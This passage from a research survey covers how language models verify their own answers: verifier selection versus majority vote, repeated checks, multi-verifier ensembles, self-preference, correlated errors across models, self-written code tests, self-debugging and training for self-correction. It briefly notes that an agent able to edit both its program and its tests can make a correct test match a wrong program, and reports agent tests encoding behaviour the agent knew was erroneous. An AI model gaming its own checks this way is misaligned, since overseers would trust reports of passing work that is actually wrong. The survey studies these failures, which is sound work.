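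On one AIME problem, a verifier identified a correct answer that a majority vote would have missed. The correct answer, 601, appeared in only one of 200 samples, while 124 samples gave the answer 1. When checking the solutions, the model scored the correct one at 98% and the popular wrong answer at 36%.

Comparing answers mattered most on MATH, where the self-checks alone did slightly worse than the vote. The top three answers there had an average score of nearly 90%, so the scores barely distinguished them. Comparison helps because models are poor at finding errors without a clue to their location, and a disagreement between two solutions shows where one of them must be wrong. Rewriting the solutions also helped, lowering the checker's rate of false acceptances from 12% to 7% and of false rejections from 11% to 7% on a set of AIME answers.

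More samples also made selection easier in one respect. Zhao and colleagues found that, on questions where the vote was wrong but at least one sample was right, accuracy rose with the number of samples, even though the verifier had more wrong answers to reject. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer with a clean, complete argument, which is easier to recognize than one with gaps in its reasoning.

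The AIME result is the weakest part of this evidence, because it comes from 15 problems and a single run. The gain on the logic puzzles, 22 more questions out of 140 than the vote, is more convincing. The procedure was also expensive, at about $650 per question before the researchers added a cheap screening step that cut the cost to about $200. And it may not work for every model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a version of it with Llama 3.3 70B on four tests, where its scores average 68.2%, compared with 68.4% for a single sample. (Their table gives the average as 66.9%, which doesn't match its own four scores.)

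### Why repeating a check stops helping

Zhao and colleagues collected pairs of right and wrong answers that had been hard for Gemini to tell apart, and asked other models which answer in each pair was right. GPT-4o was correct 43.2% of the time. Taking the majority verdict from five judgments of each pair lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 35.4% but raised o1-preview's from 84.5% to 92%.

Buvanesh and colleagues give a formula that explains why repetition can work in either direction. Take one right answer and one wrong answer to the same question, and let q be the probability that the verifier scores the wrong one at least as high. Then

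q = q² + q(1 − q)

The q² term is the squared bias, and the q(1 − q) term is the variance, which measures how much the ranking changes from one attempt to the next. If a single check ranks a pair wrongly 30% of the time, a majority of many checks will nearly always rank it correctly, but if a single check is wrong 70% of the time, the majority will nearly always be wrong. The variance disappears in both cases, but in the second, adding more checks won't correct the error.

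To see which kind of error dominates in practice, the researchers drew 128 answers per question from two small open models on mathematics, coding and puzzle problems, and had each model score its own answers repeatedly. Going from 10 to 20 rounds of scoring cut variance by 19–28% but changed squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias accounted for 66–87% of the ranking error. The accuracy of the chosen answers was still 14.3 points below coverage on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, where its accuracy leveled off about nine points below coverage with only eight candidates.

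Comparing answers can reduce the bias itself. One problem from HMMT, a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT, asks for the smallest possible value of xyz under certain conditions. Of 128 samples from GPT-OSS-20B, 45 gave the right answer, 1/576, and 67 gave 576, so a majority vote picks the wrong answer. The wrong solutions assume without justification that x, y and z are greater than 1. The model gave one of these solutions 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 attempts when scoring it alone, but only a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 when scoring it in random groups of four. Seeing both answers led the model to check whether the smaller value was allowed.

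*V1* reports the same advantage for comparing answers two at a time. On HMMT, with 16 samples per problem, pairwise comparison beat scoring each answer separately by 10.0 points for one model and 6.7 for another, though these gains amount to only three problems and two problems. In one coding example, separate scoring gave full marks to 12 of 16 candidates, and most of those 12 were wrong.

Comparing answers probably helps least when right answers are rarest. If only one of 128 answers is right, a given wrong answer will land in the same random group of four as the right one about 2% of the time. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only the top-scoring answers, but then the right answer has to be among the top when each answer is scored separately.

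### Thirty-three weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues instead built Weaver, a system that combines scores from 33 models, some of them reward models and the others ordinary language models prompted to judge answers. To test it, they had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question on four tests: MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and two sets of exam questions from many subjects.

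| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 91.9% |

Weaver recovered 82% of the headroom. This is good evidence that the shortfall is not a fixed property of the samples, since the same answers that defeated a vote were mostly recognizable to a combination of mediocre judges. (Three of the tests are multiple-choice, so some of the coverage comes from lucky guesses, which makes the result more impressive.)

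The plain average did badly because the verifiers vary greatly in quality. Weaver gives more weight to the accurate ones, but first it has to find out which they are. It does this mostly without labels, by looking at how often the verifiers agree. If two verifiers make independent errors, then

P(both accept) = p·t₁·t₂ + (1 − p)·s₁·s₂

Here p is the share of answers that are right, and each verifier accepts right answers at rate t and wrong answers at rate s, as in the filtering formula. Anyone can count how often two verifiers both accept an answer. The 33 verifiers form 528 pairs, which is enough to estimate each verifier's t and s once p is known.

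Estimating p takes labels for about 1% of the questions, or five to ten per test, which is far fewer than ordinary training needs. When the researchers used the same 1% to fit the weights directly, accuracy was about 20 points lower than with labels for all the questions. They also tried a version that groups questions by the observed ratio of right to wrong answers, which would require labels for every question. Reward models have already learned from human preferences or graded answers, so they contain much of the outside information before Weaver runs.

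The formula also depends on the verifiers making independent errors. If two of them make the same mistakes, they will agree often, and Weaver will overestimate their accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less than the last, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions.

### Checking, or checking oneself

Weaver may have succeeded because outside judges are better than a model judging itself, or only because many judges are better than one. Lu and colleagues tested the first possibility with 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from a verifier in the same family, and most from a verifier in a different family. The more accurate a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted its own wrong answers.

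For the newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models, the gain from self-verification was close to zero. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This may also explain why Song and colleagues, who tested older base models, found self-gaps that grew with scale. In *SIEVE*, Kim also found that none of six small Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models gained from a simple self-check on GSM8K.

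However, the comparison between families is not entirely fair. A strong model checking itself judges answers from a strong generator, while its results on other families are averaged over many generators, some of them much weaker. Part of its apparent improvement as a judge could come from weaker generators making mistakes that are easier to find.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, show how large that effect can be. They had 15 models check one another's answers and measured error detection only on problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the small Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

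The filtering formula shows how this difference affects accuracy. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers, and half of the generator's answers are right. If the verifier rejects 68% of the wrong ones, accuracy among accepted answers is 75%. If it rejects only 17%, accuracy is 53%, barely above the 50% without filtering.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives an example in which using a different model as the judge did not help. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged their own and one another's solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Both Gemini and GPT-5 caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's solutions than in the other models' solutions, so Gemini's poor result on its own work may be due to errors that were hard to see rather than a blind spot for its own mistakes.

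Separating these explanations requires every verifier to judge the same wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) did this with questions about medical images. Six models judged fixed sets of wrong answers from all six, without being told which model wrote each one. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a model that accepts 30% of another model's wrong answers would accept 50% to 79% of comparable wrong answers of its own. A model that misreads an image once will probably misread it again when checking, so the effect could be smaller in mathematics, where the verifier can redo a calculation another way.

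Models seem to have a particular problem checking their own work, on top of the general difficulty of checking. But skill at checking is not specific to a model's own work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained to verify their own solutions also got better at verifying other models' solutions.

### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

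Many studies have found that language models rate their own answers above those of other models. This is a bias only if their answers don't deserve the higher rating. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to separate deserved preference from bias. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, and much of the time those answers were better. Harmful preference, where a judge favors its own wrong answer over a right one, was most common on questions the judge could not solve. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to prefer their own answer. Letting the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced harmful preference.

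A judge's uncertainty can also look like self-preference. A judge that can't solve a question will often pick a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. If that answer is its own, a researcher may count the choice as bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the experiments of four influential papers with a control for this uncertainty. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in the original papers, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

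A model can accept its own wrong answer because the misunderstanding that produced the answer also makes it look right. This can happen even if the model neither recognizes nor favors its own writing. Hiding the author's name therefore doesn't prevent it, as the medical-image experiment shows, and using another model as the judge helps only if that model doesn't share the misunderstanding.

### Errors that different models share

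Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. With three wrong options, the models would pick the same one a third of the time by chance, but they agreed much more often than that. Models from the same company agreed more than others, though the company accounted for only two to seven percentage points of agreement. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes. A developer who pairs two of the best models from different companies may therefore find that their errors are less independent than expected.

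In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote scored lower partly because weaker models' votes count equally. The 98.4% figure overstates how often the models know the answer, because with 15 models and a handful of options, at least one will often guess right. Still, as with many samples from one model, the right answer is usually present but voting does not always select it.

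*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1–0.3 for people. The 0.77 figure probably overstates how similarly the models reason, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

### When another model helps

A verifier's ability matters at least as much as its independence. In Jain's experiment, a stronger verifier from another family raised selection accuracy by 3.5 points (three problems) over the model's own choices, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points (two problems). Differences this small are weak evidence on their own, but two larger studies found the same pattern.

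Zhao and colleagues had the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash judge answers written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Flash chose correctly on 7 of the AIME problems, 456 on MATH, 119 on LiveBench Math and 84 on LiveBench Reasoning. These scores were all lower than Pro's when it judged its own answers, but well above Pro's with a single answer. Using Flash as the judge was also much cheaper, at about $12 per question.

Buvanesh and colleagues had several models judge the same 128 answers from Qwen3.5-4B. On HMMT, accuracy rose from 67.6% when Qwen3.5-4B judged its own answers to 75.0% when GPT-OSS-20B judged them. On coding problems, GPT-OSS-20B raised accuracy from 57.0% to 71.6%. A larger Qwen model also did better than Qwen3.5-4B, so the verifier didn't have to come from a different model family.

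A second verifier of similar ability can still be useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. On the coding problems, Gemma-4-E4B had about the same bias as Qwen3.5-4B, but they disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs of right and wrong answers. Only Gemma was correct on 7.7% of the pairs, and only Qwen was correct on 6.2%. Replacing one judge with the other would therefore gain little, but combining them well could gain more. Weaver is an attempt to do this on a larger scale.

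A better verifier adds less when problems are hard or the generator is strong. Zhou and colleagues found that using GPT-4o as the verifier improved results more than using the small Qwen2.5-7B did when the generator was weak or middling and the problems were of medium difficulty. With a strong generator, neither verifier caught many errors. On the hardest problems, verifiers rejected more correct answers, apparently because they reached a wrong solution of their own and marked down answers that differed from it.

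Anyone with access to a stronger verifier could also ask it to solve the problem directly. None of these results shows that using a stronger model to choose among a weaker model's answers works better, though it may be cheaper when the answers are long and the verdicts are short.

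## Programs checked by tests the same model wrote

A model can only read a mathematical solution, but it can run a program and get a result from outside itself. If a function returns 1 for some input, it does so whatever the model expected.

A test combines a fact of this kind with a claim. It gives the program an input and compares the actual output with an expected one. When the same model writes the program and the test, the computer supplies the actual output, but the expected output is the model's own prediction. A failed test therefore shows that the program and the prediction disagree, without showing which is wrong. A passed test shows that they agree, which also happens when the model has misunderstood the task and made the same mistake in both. (Crashes are more informative. A program that crashes on a legitimate input is wrong, whatever the test expected.)

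Self-written tests can fail as a verifier in two ways. A wrong expected output causes false rejections, and a missing test causes false acceptances.

### Ranking programs and tests by agreement

One way to cope with unreliable tests is to write a lot of them and look for agreement. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had a model write 100 programs for each problem and, in response to a different prompt, up to 500 tests. They ran every program on every test and grouped the programs that passed exactly the same tests. Each group gets a score:

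score = number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass

The method returns a program from the highest-scoring group. It relies on two assumptions: that the model writes its programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs rarely behave alike.

This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, from 47.0% to 65.8%. Coverage over the 100 programs was 92.1%, so the method recovered 42% of the headroom. The equivalent of a majority vote, which groups programs by their outputs on the same inputs and ignores the expected outputs, reached 55.1%. The other 10.7 points came from the model's predictions of the expected outputs, so a model's predictions can help select correct programs beyond what comparing the programs' outputs achieves.

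The gains were much smaller on hard problems. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%, although the model had written a correct program for 13.9% of the problems in 1,000 attempts.

In two HumanEval examples from a weaker OpenAI model, the score picked the correct group of programs once and a wrong group once. In the first, the function has to report whether every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 30 programs got the boundary case wrong but passed 226 tests. The correct group passed only 218 but still won because it had 61 programs. In the second, the function has to sort a list in an order that depends on the sum of its first and last values. Three programs did this and passed 158 tests. Four programs added up the whole list instead and passed 138. The wrong group won because it scored 552 to the correct group's 474.

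For 53 problems, this model wrote a correct program that was not in the top group. The researchers blamed about a fifth of these failures on causes such as ambiguous descriptions and missing corner cases, and the rest on the model misunderstanding the problem. A misunderstanding breaks both of the method's assumptions because it affects the tests as well as the programs and makes the wrong programs alike.

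Better tests helped weaker models. The open model CodeGen scored 36.7% on HumanEval when it chose among its programs using its own tests, and 47.7% when it used tests from code-davinci-002.

### Repair with trustworthy tests

To repair a program, a model has to work out why it failed, whereas choosing among programs only requires judging whether each one works. In self-repair, a model is given its failing program and the error message, explains what went wrong, and writes a new version. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, using the benchmarks' own tests instead of the model's judgment to determine whether each program passed.

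"Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" compared self-repair with using the same number of samples to write fresh programs. On APPS, a set of problems from coding websites, GPT-4's pass rate when it wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once was 1.05 times its pass rate with 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each, its pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Starting from more programs helped more than repairing the same program repeatedly.

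Explaining the errors was the weakest step in GPT-4's repairs. The researchers asked 16 programmers to explain the errors in 40 of GPT-4's failing programs, then had GPT-4 attempt repairs using either their explanations or its own. Its repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. On the hardest problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. The programmers sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

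### Debugging against wrong expected outputs

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had models debug their programs without an outside checker. Four models each wrote a program and ten tests for every problem. If the program failed any of the tests, the model revised it, up to twice. The researchers then graded the final program with the benchmark's tests. They used HumanEval, a similar set called MBPP, and 450 newer contest problems from LiveCodeBench. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of the first two with many more grading tests.

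The models were better at writing individual tests than whole suites. On HumanEval, 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were right, but only 59% of its ten-test suites had no wrong ones. If the errors had fallen at random, only about a third of the suites would have had none, so the errors must cluster on certain problems. The suite figure matters more here, because a single failed test triggers a revision. With 20 tests per problem, only 48% of the suites were free of errors, and GPT-4o's score after a round of debugging was slightly lower than with ten.

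The researchers compared three kinds of feedback:

- Pass or fail. The model learns only that its program failed.
- Details. The model also sees the input, the expected output and the actual output.
- Traces. The model sees the input and the values of the program's variables at each stage of the run, but no expected output and no verdict.

The table shows scores after two rounds.

| Model | Test set | First program | Pass or fail | Details | Traces |
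|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval+ | 87.8% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HumanEval+ | 89.0% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | HumanEval+ | 73.8% | 69.5% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HumanEval+ | 81.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | LiveCodeBench | 46.0% | 49.1% | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LiveCodeBench | 55.8% | 55.8% | 49.3% | 56.4% |
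| Llama-3-70B | LiveCodeBench | 30.2% | 27.8% | 27.8% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | LiveCodeBench | 35.8% | 34.7% | 32.0% | 36.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell the most. Detailed feedback from its own tests lowered its HumanEval+ score from 89.0% to 79.3%, while detailed feedback from the benchmark's tests raised it to 94.5%.

Giving the model the details of a failed test usually did more harm than telling it only that the test had failed, probably because the model tries to match the expected output even when that output is wrong. In one example, GPT-4o wrote a correct function and then a test that expected 1 when the correct output was 4. After seeing the failed test, it changed the function and broke it.

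### Why the same loop helped on harder problems

By contrast, one round of pass-or-fail feedback raised GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench from 46.0% to 49.3%. The gain is surprising because expected outputs should be harder to predict on harder problems.

Chen, Tao and colleagues explain the difference by how many of the rejected programs deserved it. With p, t and s as in the filtering formula from the first section,

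share of rejections that are false = p(1 − t) / (p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − s))

Suppose a set of tests rejects 30% of correct programs and 80% of incorrect ones. If 90 of 100 programs are correct, the tests reject 27 correct programs and 8 incorrect ones, so 77% of the rejections are false. If only 46 are correct, the tests reject about 14 correct programs and 43 incorrect ones, so 24% of the rejections are false. The same tests may therefore help when about half the programs are incorrect, even though they do harm when 90% are correct.

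The researchers found this pattern. On HumanEval and MBPP, most of the programs that failed the models' own tests were right, and on LiveCodeBench most were wrong. (One sentence in the paper states the LiveCodeBench result the other way round, but the explanation that follows makes sense only in this direction.)

This can't be the whole explanation, because if it were, the models with the most wrong programs would gain the most. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the lowest scores on LiveCodeBench, and both scored even lower with pass-or-fail feedback. Rejecting a wrong program helps only if the model can then fix it. After two rounds, three of the four models lost between 1.9 and 7.5 points on the easy problems, where most first programs were right. None lost points on the medium problems, but only GPT-4o gained much (6.9 points).

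Traces mostly avoided the damage because they leave out the model's prediction. The model still has to judge the program's behavior, but against the task description instead of a number it guessed earlier. In the example above, GPT-4o kept its correct function when it saw a trace instead of the failed test. On LiveCodeBench, traces raised every model's score, but by at most 1.6 points after two rounds, and GPT-4o did better with only a pass or fail result.

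Other systems try to fix the tests. *TDD-Agent* (2026) lets a model revise its tests as well as its program after a failure. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses agreement between programs and tests, as in CodeT, to discard invalid tests. Either method can remove wrong expected outputs, but neither adds information about what the task requires. A model that can change both the program and the tests can also make them agree by changing a correct test to match a wrong program.

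### When the coder and the tester share a mistake

In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this weakness by adding a misleading sentence to each problem description, for example one implying that a list is already sorted. They left the grading tests unchanged. A model wrote 64 programs and chose among them using tests it had written from the same description. The five models were old: DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, GPT-4o-mini and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

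Choosing programs by self-written tests beat taking a single sample in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, even with the misleading sentence. With the original descriptions, the gains ranged from half a point to 23.5 points. The largest was on LiveCodeBench, where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 52.1% to 75.7%. These results look better than the debugging results partly because this method never changes a program, so a wrong test cannot break correct code. Because the comparison is with a single sample, it doesn't show that choosing by tests beats a majority vote.

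The misleading sentence lowered the accuracy of the chosen programs by 4 to 14 points in every combination, partly because the models wrote worse programs and partly because they wrote worse tests. In one problem, the chosen program assumed that every number after the first even one in a list would also be even, which was plausible if the list was sorted. None of the tests contained a list that broke this pattern, so the program scored well and the method chose it over a correct one in the same pool.

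The researchers measured the share of tests containing an input that contradicted the false premise. It fell by 9.6 percentage points for the 7B Qwen model, 12.9 for the 14B model and 18.9 for the 32B model, so the drop grew with model size within this family. An irrelevant but true sentence had little effect. When the researchers kept the same programs and removed the misleading sentence only from the prompt for writing tests, the models passed over fewer correct programs.

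A careful human tester who believed the description might also skip unsorted lists, so this may not be a failure of verification. But a model can also introduce the false premise itself by misreading an accurate description, as happened in most of the CodeT failures that the researchers examined. More tests from the same source then help little. In the main mitigation experiment, extra tests raised the accuracy of the chosen programs by one point, while a separate check that did not rely on the premise raised it by about five, a difference of only a handful of problems.

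### Suites that miss half the faults

The loops described so far used short problems and models that are now dated. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested recent coding agents on 165 complete command-line applications. For each one, an agent had to write a full test suite from a specification, typically more than 5,000 words long, without seeing the application.

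To measure how thorough each suite was, the researchers made an average of 74 mutants of each application, where a mutant is a copy deliberately broken to violate a single requirement. A suite catches a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on the mutant but passes on the original. The agents also wrote versions of the applications from the same specifications, and the researchers graded these with a reference test suite.

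| Agent's model | Mutants caught | Valid tests | Reference tests its program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

A test is valid if the original application passes it. The best agents' expected outputs were therefore nearly all correct, and their main weakness was leaving out tests. One application has a search command that accepts several files, and one mutant of the application ignores the second file. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test with two files and caught the mutant. GPT-5.6 Sol used only one file and missed it. Some tests ran the right command but checked too little of the output. When a mutant produced a script for the wrong command shell, Opus's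 test checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands, so the mutant passed.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the original application to run while it wrote its tests. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol could run the application to get the right output for any input, but it still had to work out which inputs were worth trying.

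Raising Sol's reasoning effort from low to its highest tested setting increased its score from 31.3% to 46.5%. At the default setting, Sol's suites were only about a fifth the size of the reference suites, while Opus's were nearly as large. But a larger suite isn't always better. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark in which agents fill particular gaps in existing tests, reports that stronger models write fewer and more precise tests. TestSuiteBench rewards size more because its mutants are spread across the whole specification.

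The test suites from Opus, Sol and Gemini together caught 59% of mutants, compared with 54% for Opus's suite alone. This small gain fits the earlier evidence that different models make correlated errors.

### Can agents build software they cannot verify?

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify, but the two results that seem to support this measure different tasks. GPT-6 Astra's programs passed 93% of the reference tests, while its test suites caught only half of the mutants (programs with planted faults). A programmer can write a single loop that handles any number of files without thinking about the case of two files, but a tester has to think of that case and write a test for it. Catching every planted fault would be hard even for someone who understood the software perfectly.

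The scale is also strict. The reference suite catches 100% of the mutants because the researchers discarded any that it missed. They also designed the mutants to be hard to catch by accident, and 73% of them are caught by only one reference test. A random half of a reference suite's tests would catch half of those mutants and at least three-quarters of the others, or about 57% in total, which is close to Claude Opus 5's score of 55.5%. The typical reference suite has 679 tests, so even half of one is substantial.

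No human testers took part, so the study doesn't show whether people would do better from the same specification. A coding agent built the reference suites from each project's own tests and the application's observed behavior, so they aren't a purely human standard. That agent had far more information than the agents in the experiment.

Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, compared tests written by agents with tests written by humans. They removed the tests from 240 open-source projects and had agents write new ones with access to the code. They then measured how many mutants each suite caught, where a mutant is a version of the code with a simple edit, such as a plus swapped for a minus. Claude Opus 5's suites caught 81.8% of them, compared with 62.5% for the projects' original tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's caught 72.4%, though on large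 projects its suites were only about as good as the human ones.

These agents had an easier task because they could take the expected outputs from the code. Tests written this way can catch later changes that break a working program, but they can't reveal that the program was wrong to begin with. In a follow-up, the researchers found faulty expectations in 11.1% of 675 GPT-5.6 runs. Some tests required behavior that the agent had recognized as an error, and others checked so little that they no longer established the intended property.

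Egashira and colleagues' conclusion holds in a narrower form. An agent's own test suite is good at showing that a program has problems, but passing it is weak evidence that the program meets its specification. If a program has five independent faults and a suite has a 55.5% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one 98% of the time but all five only 5% of the time. An agent may also find its own faults harder to catch than planted ones, since it may overlook the same requirement when writing the program and the tests. The mutation score does not measure this directly, but running each agent's suite on its own program would.

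Real projects would probably be even harder, because the specifications in TestSuiteBench are much more detailed than ordinary documentation. On 30 applications, replacing these specifications with the developers' own documentation cut Sol's score from 25.5% to 4.0%.

### Right programs that fail the tests

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *TestPrism* that false rejections remain a problem even when a high share of tests are valid. They gave agents 300 tasks and ran each resulting test suite on ten programs the agent had not seen, five right and five wrong.

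Claude Fable 5.1 did best of the 14 configurations tested. Its test suites accepted the main reference solution and rejected the unfixed starting program on 59.7% of the tasks. But they accepted only 72.7% of the other correct programs and rejected 79.3% of the incorrect ones. They judged all ten programs and the starting program correctly on only 28% of the tasks.

These rates would make a useful filter. If half of the candidate programs were right, 78% of those that Fable's suites accepted would be. In a debugging loop, however, they are close to the invented rates used above to explain the losses on HumanEval. If 90% of the programs were right, about three-quarters of the rejections would be false. (The rates come from programs by various models. Fable might accept more of its own right programs, because its tests would share their assumptions, but for the same reason it might also accept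 more of its own wrong ones.)

Of 286 failures from six models, half came from faulty checks and 35% from behavior that the tests did not cover. A faulty check can require a detail that the task leaves open, and so reject a correct program that implements it differently. TestSuiteBench's specifications are detailed, so they leave fewer such details open. The benchmark also counts valid tests individually, whereas in TestPrism a single bad test is enough to reject a program. Even if 96% of its tests were valid, a suite of 600 would contain about 24 bad ones.

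### What agents use their tests for

If agents' tests are this unreliable for checking whether code is correct, it matters how much agents depend on them. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined 5,000 attempts by six models to fix real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-screened issues. In 3,000 of these attempts, 500 per model, the agents could choose whether to write tests. In those attempts, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files 2.4% of the time and solved 71.8% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them 97.6% of the time and solved 63.4%.

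Different models vary in many other ways, so for the other 2,000 attempts the researchers changed the instructions and ran four of the models again:

| Model | New instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
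| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the differences in issues solved is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction almost every time, but it solved the same number of issues as before. It solved 27 that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved.

This doesn't show that self-written tests are worthless. Each model made only one attempt per issue under each instruction, and the two models that stopped writing tests solved fewer issues. For Kimi, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The agents could still run the project's existing tests and try commands without saving them to a file. The experiment therefore measures what new test files add when agents can still check their work in other ways, including with human-written tests.

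The effect may also have been small because the agents used the test files more to see what a program did than to judge it. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for an issue it went on to solve, they contained on average 20 statements that printed a value and only five that checked one against a condition. Much like the traces in Chen, Tao and colleagues' experiment, a printed value gives the model a fact without requiring it to make a prediction.

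Tests seem to help more when they start from a known failure. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) has an agent write several tests that reproduce a reported bug, then uses the results of running them to diagnose the cause. It solved 59.4% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of issues, at $0.64 per issue, while the simple agent that Chen, Peng and colleagues used solved 50.5% at $0.52. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) reports that one agent's success rate rose by 2.4–4.1% when it used a better selection of the project's existing tests, and by 9.4–12.9% when it was also given generated tests that reproduced the bug.

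A test that reproduces a reported bug is easier to trust than an ordinary self-written test, for two reasons. The person who reported the bug has described what the program does wrong, so the model doesn't decide the expected output entirely on its own. The test also has to fail on the existing code, which the model can confirm by running the test before changing the code.

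## Models trained to correct themselves while reasoning

Huang and colleagues' experiments tested whether models could correct themselves when prompted, which the models' training had probably never rewarded. The main reply was that models can learn to self-correct if their training rewards good revisions. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gave the first strong evidence for this with a method called SCoRe.

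### Why imitating corrections fails

The obvious way to teach a model self-correction is to train it on examples. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve competition problems from MATH, then told it that there might be an error and had it revise its solutions. They built two training sets from the results. One kept only the revisions that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the other paired wrong answers with right ones. They also made a second version of each set that added pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave right answers alone.

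The table shows the results on 500 test problems. The last two columns are shares of all the problems.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful revisions, plus right answers left alone | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
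| Wrong answers paired with right ones, plus right answers left alone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

At best, training by imitation made the model's revisions less harmful. In the last imitation run, the second answer was never better or worse than the first. Kumar and colleagues call this "behavior collapse", meaning that the model learns to write a good first answer and then change little or nothing.

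The other problem is distribution shift. The examples contain errors the model made before training, but the trained model makes different ones. During training on the paired answers, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old errors and worse at correcting its own. Similarly, in a test on short Python programs, training on pairs made Gemini 1.0 Pro almost as good as SCoRe did at repairing another model's faulty programs (59.8% against 60.6%), but its accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own.

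### Rewarding the revision

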